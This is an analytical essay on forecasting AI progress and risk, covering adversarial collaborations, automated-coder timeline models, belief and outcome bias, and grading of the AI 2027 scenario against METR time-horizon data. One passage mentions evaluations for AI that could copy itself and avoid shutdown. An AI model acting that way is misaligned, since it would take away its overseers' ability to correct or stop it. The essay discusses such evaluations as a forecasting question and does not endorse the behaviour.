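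McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because the websites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The scores also measure how much people *expect* to change their minds, so someone with a bad model of AI risk could give answers that look very informative.

One question had opposite effects on the two groups. If no AI with general abilities met certain safety tests by 2070, the experts would on average have raised their estimates of the risk of extinction by half, and the superforecasters would have lowered theirs by a fifth. The superforecasters may have pictured a world where nobody had built such an AI. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post on LessWrong, describes a related limit of comparing answers to conditional questions. People who disagree often divide up the world differently, so a question that makes sense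 to one person may not fit the way another thinks about the problem.

Combining questions requires large tables again. For four of the best questions, the superforecasters had to judge all 16 combinations of yes and no answers, and ten questions would have required 1,024.

### Two camps look for the question that divides them

In April and May 2023 the institute had run an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree investigate the disagreement together. Its aim was to find questions that would bring two opposed groups closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 22 participants. The concerned group consisted of 11 experts, and the sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts. They read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median member of the concerned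 group 31.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, during the debate, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical one. Little of even this small convergence was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

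Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

The best question the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

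That looks like a poor return on eight weeks, but the equation from the conditional tree helps to explain it. Suppose a concerned person is at 25% and would move to 6.2% if some event happened and 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic is at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Both think the event has a 20% chance. If it happens, the gap between them shrinks from 24 points to under 3. If it doesn't, the gap grows to about 29. On average it is

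0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 ≈ 24

which is where it started. This is true of any event whose probability the two people agree on, since neither can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. They can expect to converge only through an event that one of them thinks is more likely than the other does. The groups disagreed too little about what would happen by 2030 for any question they examined to close much of the gap.

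They also agreed about much of the longer term. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, within the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about timing and what happens after powerful AI arrives. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

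The concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust. This may be partly because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs an argument for it, while a sceptic can point to the record. Still, an argument that hasn't persuaded careful readers after 80 hours probably needs a larger allowance for hidden flaws. The allowance shouldn't be huge here, because the institute chose these sceptics for their low estimates, and superforecasters earn their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so.

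### Asking the same people again

Another way to learn from forecasts is to repeat a question and see which way the answers move. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a monthly panel survey about AI. In April and May 2026, the survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040.

The answers use a scale Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is the rise of humans. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The superforecasters' answers were almost the same.

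Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of watching AI develop seem to have done more to narrow the gap between these two groups than eight weeks of debate did for the camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The comparison is loose, because the adversarial collaboration involved different people and was about extinction, a much narrower question.

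The same survey gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, but its definition is demanding. The AI must outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person, and more than half of the panel must agree that such an AI exists. Anyone quoting the date should quote the definition too, because a forecaster could expect AI to take over most office work well before 2050 and still accept this median.

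### Three methods, one date

People trust an answer more when several methods give it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used three methods to forecast an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The project's earlier model relied on time horizons, but nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need or how sharply the trend would bend upwards. The new version adds two more starting points, or anchors, one of which is revenue. The project fits a curve to the leading company's revenue as its models improve, then guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder.

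The other new anchor, which the project prefers, is the *coding speed-up*, meaning how many times faster AI makes the company's engineers. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the project assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. If s is today's speed-up, S the one an automated coder would give, and T the doubling time, the wait is

T × log₂[(S − 1) ÷ (s − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates are s = 2, S = 20 and T = 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which means the spring of 2028. Each of the other values below comes from the project's own discussion of the evidence:

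| Change | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| It needs a speed-up of 32, not 20 | 25 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 |
| Today's speed-up is 4, not 2 | 13 |
| Today's speed-up is 1.04, not 2 | 44 |

The forecast hardly depends on the target, which is its main advantage over using time horizons. It does depend heavily on today's speed-up, for which the evidence is poor. The 4 comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff judged their own productivity, and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. The 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Measuring today's speed-up carefully would improve this forecast more than arguing further about what an automated coder needs.

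Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave basically the same date, and took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods could go wrong separately, but each forecaster chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Eli Lifland had seen results from the simple speed-up model before choosing his inputs for it.

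The methods also share most of their modelling. Each anchor sets how capable an AI must be to count as an automated coder, and the same model then estimates when AI will reach that level. If the supply of computing power grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early. The evidence overlaps too, since Anthropic is a major source for both the speed-up and the revenue trend.

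A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n estimates each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n]

Suppose three methods are each typically wrong by two years. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be wrong by 1.2 years. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the average would still be wrong by 1.9 years, so the second and third methods would add almost nothing. Nobody knows the true correlation here, but 0.8 seems closer to it than zero. A better test would have three teams each choose the inputs for one method without seeing the others' work.

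The forecasters allow for flaws in the model. The model gave one of them a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which the forecaster lowered to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moves the date later to allow for mistakes. The old model's median for a slightly stronger milestone was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, which Lifland now thinks looks more accurate.

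The probabilities behind these dates are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow development has to account for that separately. If the chance of an automated coder by 2030 is 60% at full speed and 20% after a slowdown, and a slowdown is 40% likely, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 44%.

### Does splitting a question make the answer better?

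Networks, trees and models all break a hard question into easier ones, which psychologists call *decomposition*. The best-known experiments are about quantities. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (1994) gave 280 people ten problems that could be answered by multiplying several smaller estimates together. Decomposition made the answers more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made them less accurate on other problems.

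Suppose you split a quantity into three factors, and your estimate of each is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 10, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of 2. If all three errors go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 8.

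Forecasts about AI are uncertain enough to qualify, but the experiments used quantities that researchers could look up, unlike the chance of a catastrophe. Results are less encouraging when people also have to express their uncertainty. Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theodore Mullin (1993) asked people for probability distributions and found that decomposition didn't clearly improve either their accuracy or how well they judged their own uncertainty.

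AI forecasters don't automatically benefit from more structure either. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts on several language models and found that most made little difference to accuracy. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, while encouraging Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts noticeably worse. Those models are old, and a prompt is a much weaker aid than a network that does the arithmetic for the model. Larger tests are also becoming practical. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and determined the answers several months later. A researcher can use a set like that to compare the same AI's scores when it answers each question directly and when it splits the question up first.

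Until there is better evidence for questions like these, it makes sense to estimate the answer directly before filling in the tables, then investigate any large difference between that estimate and the network's result. Suppose you estimate a 30% chance that programming hours will fall, but the network gives 56%. With the other entries unchanged, the network would give 30% only if a large saving in labour were 98% likely to bring a surge in demand. If you don't believe that, and the other entries still look right, the direct estimate is probably the one to change.

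## Judging the steps after the outcome is known

Once the outcome of a forecast is known, forecasters who want to do better next time have to judge each step of the argument separately. An argument with faulty steps can still lead to a correct forecast by luck, and a single bad input can make the forecast wrong even when the other steps are sound. People tend to miss this because they judge the whole argument by its result.

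### True conclusions from bad steps

Consider this short argument:

1. Every AI that can do a five-hour programming job is a neural network.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 is a neural network.
3. So Claude Opus 4.6 can do a five-hour programming job.

Both premises are true, and the conclusion is true for other reasons. METR estimated in early 2026 that this model could complete jobs of about 12 hours half the time. The argument is still invalid, since the same reasoning would imply that CheXNet, a neural network that detects pneumonia, can program.

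A bad step can produce a correct answer, and the quickest way to expose it is to try the same step on another case. Schoolchildren sometimes simplify 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, which gives the correct answer, 1/4. Crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3.

If a valid argument's conclusion turns out to be false, at least one of its premises must be false, but the outcome alone doesn't show which. An invalid argument can reach a false conclusion even when all its premises are true.

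In mathematics, a step is locally valid if it produces only true statements from true statements. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*, points out that a step's validity doesn't depend on whether the final conclusion is true. He wants people to enforce the rules against fallacies even when they like an argument's conclusion.

The two sides of a dispute about AI often use the same kind of step, such as extending a past record into the future. One person argues that AI will keep improving quickly because it has done so for years, and another argues that predictions of AI catastrophe will never come true because none has so far. Anyone who accepts the first argument but rejects the second needs to explain the difference, perhaps by pointing to the causes that keep progress going. If each side excuses its own bad steps, neither can persuade the other except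 by waiting for the outcome.

### How the conclusion affects our judgement of the steps

Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983) measured how strongly belief bias affects people's judgement of logic. They gave people short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. One valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some cigarettes are not addictive. From the same premises, an invalid argument concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which everyone knows to be true. Across three experiments, people accepted these shares of the arguments:

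| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Validity still raised acceptance, by 46 percentage points for unbelievable conclusions but only 18 for believable ones. Psychologists disagree about the reason. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit (2010) argued that believable conclusions make people readier to answer "valid" without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Whatever the explanation, we will probably accept a bad argument for something we already believe.

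Language models have a similar bias. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found that models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer was also believable. Leonardo Bertolazzi, Albert Gatt and Raffaella Bernardi (2024) reduced most of the bias by training models further on logic problems, but showing them worked examples did not. Marco Valentino and colleagues (2025) improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points by changing models' internal activity as they reasoned. The models in these studies are old, and current ones can write long proofs that a computer checks. As a precaution, a forecaster who asks a model to check an informal argument can still replace the subject matter with letters and see whether the verdict changes.

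Knowing the result causes a related mistake called outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described decisions to students and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one. In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision higher when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the man had died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. They did this even though they said, when asked, that outcomes shouldn't count.

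Baron and Hershey made sure the students had all the information the doctor had. Readers of a forecast rarely have everything the forecaster had. They can't see how carefully the forecaster checked the data or which doubts went unmentioned, so they can learn something about the reasoning from the result, but less than it seems. Silver's 2% for Trump, for example, may have been a reasonable forecast even though Trump won.

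### How much credit a correct forecast earns

The likelihood ratio gives the size of the credit. Let M be the claim that an argument's mechanism is right, and E the outcome it predicted. Then

P(M|E) = P(M) × P(E|M) ÷ [P(M) × P(E|M) + P(not M) × P(E|not M)]

Suppose you gave the mechanism a 30% chance beforehand. It made the outcome 80% likely, and its rivals, taken together, made it 60% likely. The outcome occurs, so

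P(M|E) = 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.66 = 36%

The forecast was right, but belief in the mechanism behind it rose by only six percentage points because the rival explanations led to much the same forecast. If the outcome had not occurred, belief in the mechanism would have fallen to 0.06 ÷ 0.34, or 18%. When nearly all the explanations lead to the same forecast, a wrong forecast can therefore lower belief in the mechanism more than a correct one can raise it.

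Predictions about the steps in between can earn much more, provided that rivals wouldn't make them:

| Prediction | Chance if the mechanism is right | Chance if it is wrong | Belief if it comes true (from 30%) | Belief if it fails (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final outcome above | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Something everyone expects | 95% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| An intermediate step that rivals doubt | 70% | 10% | 75% | 13% |

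The last prediction was less likely to come true than the others, and it is far more useful. You can find one like it by asking what should happen soon if your mechanism is right and would surprise someone who rejects it.

Correct predictions count as separate pieces of evidence only if each could have failed while the others succeeded. If one new model raises the scores on five benchmarks in the same week, five correct predictions of those increases are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

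### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because it made many dated predictions about steps on the way to AGI. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2027, that would therefore be only modest evidence against them.

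AI Futures Project's method is to write a detailed account of how you think the future will go, wait, check whether events are following roughly the same path, and then speed up or slow down your forecast to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) applied this method in February and put progress at about 65% of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a development that the scenario places 12 months away takes about 18 months.

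The 65% figure is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly beat the prediction, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as the scenario predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The total also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. That is a fair reason, but anyone who picks an averaging method after seeing the results can still choose badly.

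By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. This doesn't mean progress had sped up by that much, because they had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation. Some of the scenario had also turned out wrong. In it, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority by mid-2026, but they saw no sign that this had happened.

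These grades are strong evidence against the prediction that AI would stall, but much weaker evidence for the scenario's central mechanism, in which AI speeds up AI research and each gain speeds up the next. Someone who attributed progress entirely to more chips and more money could also have expected most of those numbers to rise quickly. The pace method can't distinguish between the two explanations, because almost any growing quantity grows at some percentage of the predicted speed.

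### Fast progress and the shape of the curve

Time horizons check the 2025 model behind the scenario more directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have 50%-success horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025.

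This looks like a success for AI 2027, whose model started with a doubling time of 4.5 months and often made each doubling 10% quicker than the last. But a simpler forecast fits just as well. The table starts three curves in March 2025:

| Curve | Growth by November 2026 | Doubling time by then | Growth by September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 22× | 4.5 months | 102× |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 47× | 3.6 months | 320× |
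| Starts at 4.5 months, each doubling 10% quicker | 48× | 2.5 months | 1,400× |

After 20 months, the steady 3.6-month curve and the accelerating one reach almost the same point, so an average doubling time of 3.6 months is consistent with both. Distinguishing them would require knowing whether the doubling time fell from 4.5 months to 2.5 during the period, and new models arrive too irregularly to measure that well. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

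One of the model's predictions looks wrong. In the central version that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, the horizon at 80% success is about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's 27-hour figure is for 50% success, and the 80% horizon is always shorter. Companies have stronger unreleased AI models, but the public ones are far below this curve.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which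 the reanalysis could not test.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A bend in the curve could come partly from the choice of tasks. The AI 2027 model started from 15 minutes, in the middle of that two-to-30-minute range.

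In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that the tasks are too tidy. Naam compared the AI 2027 curve with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that at 80% success the scenario's horizons were 111 and 114 times too long. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the curve as describing ordinary work. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So at a success rate of roughly 50%, the internal horizon is a few hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

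Critics have also objected that some tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of the jobs that staff give an agent, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time, and one that made a few ordinary mistakes would fall below 80% on tasks of any length. The comparison at an 80% success rate may therefore exaggerate the gap, but a tenfold gap at a 50% success rate would still matter a great deal to a forecast of automated research.

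Critics can also reject a model too early. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Another reader called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve, because AI 2027's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. But the graph contained an error. In February, horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace on the published graph but 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the actual model. The reader had refuted the graph rather than the model, though later data went against the model too.

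### Evidence about the mechanism itself

The most informative result for AI 2027 came in November 2026, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario.

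Few rivals would have predicted that, so the mechanism deserves real credit for it. The forecasters' newer model deserves none. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given an acceleration of that size less than a 4% chance. Suppose you had been 80% sure that the model was about right, and thought a 1.7-fold acceleration would be 20% likely if it was wrong. Your confidence in the model should now be

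0.8 × 0.04 ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.032 ÷ 0.072 = 44%

The story written in 2025 did better on this point than the more careful model built to replace its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. They still changed their forecasts, and all of them now expect that an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

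The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, with the same 80% share, AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that much of the evidence METR had found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders can't check the step that now matters most.

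*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) is a good example of judging the links one at a time. Davidson's earlier model let AI speed up its own development, and he now describes that feedback loop as three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

The report greatly strengthened Davidson's belief in the first link, because a moderate improvement in AI had added a lot of labour. It strengthened Davidson's belief in the second link less. Some economists had argued that extra labour would achieve little without extra computing power. A doubling of speed rules out the strongest version of that view, because the growth of computing power had not accelerated, but a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later. The report also slightly strengthened Davidson's belief in the third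 link.

Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. Sceptics who doubt that AI supplied the extra labour need another explanation for the faster progress that the report describes. The obvious one is that each unit of research effort achieves more than they thought, which would strengthen the third link.

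### Which reasons failed

Forecasters who expected slower progress should be judged the same way, and recent reviews of their predictions make this possible. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also underestimated progress. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

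Todd's main argument was that the four drivers of progress, including larger training runs and more computation per question, would all keep working, and so far they have. The forecasts were too low because Todd wasn't sure that the faster progress of 2024 would last, so many of them fell between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed again.

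Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas than there turned out to be. This reason failed outright. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The median forecast in a late 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers had been about 2054. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. People who were wrong about benchmarks could still be right about the economy, because the link between benchmark results and economic effects is a separate claim.

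Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made predictions about 2025. Some of them had written down their reasons, so we can compare those with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result | A reason people gave | How the reason did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on Cybench, a hacking test | 62% | 82% | Companies would avoid reporting alarming scores | Failed |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% | Companies work hard to improve this score | Probably true, but the forecast was too high |
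| Will OpenAI raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high"? | 30% | Yes | AI would struggle to invent truly new threats | Apparently true, but there was another route to "high" |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Revenue grows two- or threefold a year | Failed, and the starting figure was out of date |

The question about biological risk is an example of an omitted pathway. OpenAI's rule allowed a "high" rating if a model either helped experts create a new threat or gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Many forecasters had good reason to doubt that a model would help experts create a new threat, but they underestimated the chance that it would help people with basic training.

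The revenue forecast was too low for two reasons. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold from the true one. Each error lowered the forecast by a factor of about 1.4. A forecaster who blamed the whole miss on underestimating demand would correct the growth rate too much next time.

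The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed a slower forecast to AI 2027's original research, expecting superhuman coders in about 2032. It gave three reasons for delay: obstacles in research, companies' commercial priorities and government intervention. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the date to 2031. Its author still thinks all three are real but now doubts they will slow development much.

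Government intervention shows why that doubt is reasonable. The forecasters correctly predicted that the American government would intervene. But the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on its models, which would not obviously slow AI down, so the link from intervention to delay looks weak.

The review is less convincing when it lists parallels between AI 2027 and the news. It compares the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic with a passage in which a company sidelines individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. This is weak evidence because the parallel is so loose that most political thrillers would contain a similar one. A better parallel is the scenario's claim that training an AI to write code would also make it good at hacking. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which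 supports a specific causal link.

You can sometimes check a reason before the outcome is known. In a November 2024 talk, Ed Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic, argued that big technology companies were pushing AI out of desperation because they no longer knew how to grow, and called Meta "kind of a dying company". In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, danluu compares this with Meta's accounts. Revenue had risen 16% in 2023 and operating income 62%, and both rose by at least 20% in each of the next two years. Meta could still decline one day, but figures available when Zitron spoke already made his premise doubtful.

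### Whether a wrong date refutes the steps behind it

If a conclusion needs every link in a chain, the chance that a particular link failed, once you know that the conclusion did, is

P(link failed | conclusion failed) = P(link failed) ÷ P(conclusion failed)

Suppose an argument has ten independent links, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is about 35%, so if there is no other route to the conclusion, it will be false about 65% of the time. When it is false, each link has a 0.10 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%, chance of being false and is still about 85% likely to be true. A critic who then dismisses all ten links is probably wrong about eight or nine of them.

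When the conclusion turns out to be wrong, the links that were weakest beforehand are the most likely to have failed. If three links were each 95% likely to hold and a fourth was 50% likely, the conclusion fails 57% of the time. When it does, there is an 88% chance that the weak link failed, and only a 9% chance for each of the others. This works only if you recorded the probabilities before you knew the result, because afterwards it is very easy to remember having doubted the link that failed, even if you hadn't.

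A predicted date depends on quantities as well as yes-or-no claims, so a forecaster can name the right causes in the right order and still be wrong by ten years. In Cotra's Bio Anchors report, most of the structure held up, but one badly estimated growth rate caused much of the error.

But not every late forecast should be excused. If the author moves the date back every year and changes nothing else, no evidence can count against the argument. Readers can check the intermediate steps to tell whether a forecast is only running late. If it is, some steps should have already happened and others should be measurably closer than they were. If there has been no progress on any of them, the delay counts against the mechanism as well as the date.

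### A record to keep in advance

All of this marking depends on notes made before the outcome is known. The essential notes are each link, its probability given the earlier links, and what would show it to be false by a certain date. It also helps to note how likely the link would be if your mechanism were wrong, because you need that figure to calculate credit.

Here is an example for the claim that AI will make AI research accelerate and keep accelerating. The forecaster gives the mechanism a 30% chance, and all the numbers are for illustration:

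| Link | Chance if the mechanism is right | Chance if it is wrong | What would show the link false |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, AI agents finish 80% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at a leading company unaided | 70% | 50% | The company's figure for December 2027 is below 80% |
| By mid-2028, the extra labour has doubled the pace of research, though computing power grows no faster than before | 50% | 15% | An outside assessment puts the speed-up below 2, or computing power explains it |
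| The pace is higher again a year later | 40% | 5% | The same assessment, repeated in mid-2029, finds no increase |

If the first link comes true, belief in the mechanism rises only from 30% to about 38%, because good agents would be fairly likely even if the mechanism were wrong. If the second link also comes true, belief rises to 67%. The forecaster can see in advance that the second check could raise belief much more, and can press companies to publish the data needed for it.

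The record should also specify the grading method in advance, including how to average the results and what to do if a benchmark disappears. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks during 2025, so nobody could settle the survey's question about it. If you change your mind, the change should go in a new entry with a date and a reason, and the old entry should stay as it is.

A forecast can turn out to be more accurate than its author's later criticism of it suggests. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. After METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative, but warned that the new estimate could be from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November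 figure of up to 27 hours is very close to the January median, if the old and new tasks are comparable.

One success like that, or even a handful, doesn't show that a forecaster's percentages are reliable. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20 separate links an 80% chance each, about 16 should hold, but anything from 13 to 18 is normal. A forecaster who records only final outcomes might need decades to collect 20 results. One who also records the links could do it in a few years, and would also learn which kinds of step they tend to get wrong.
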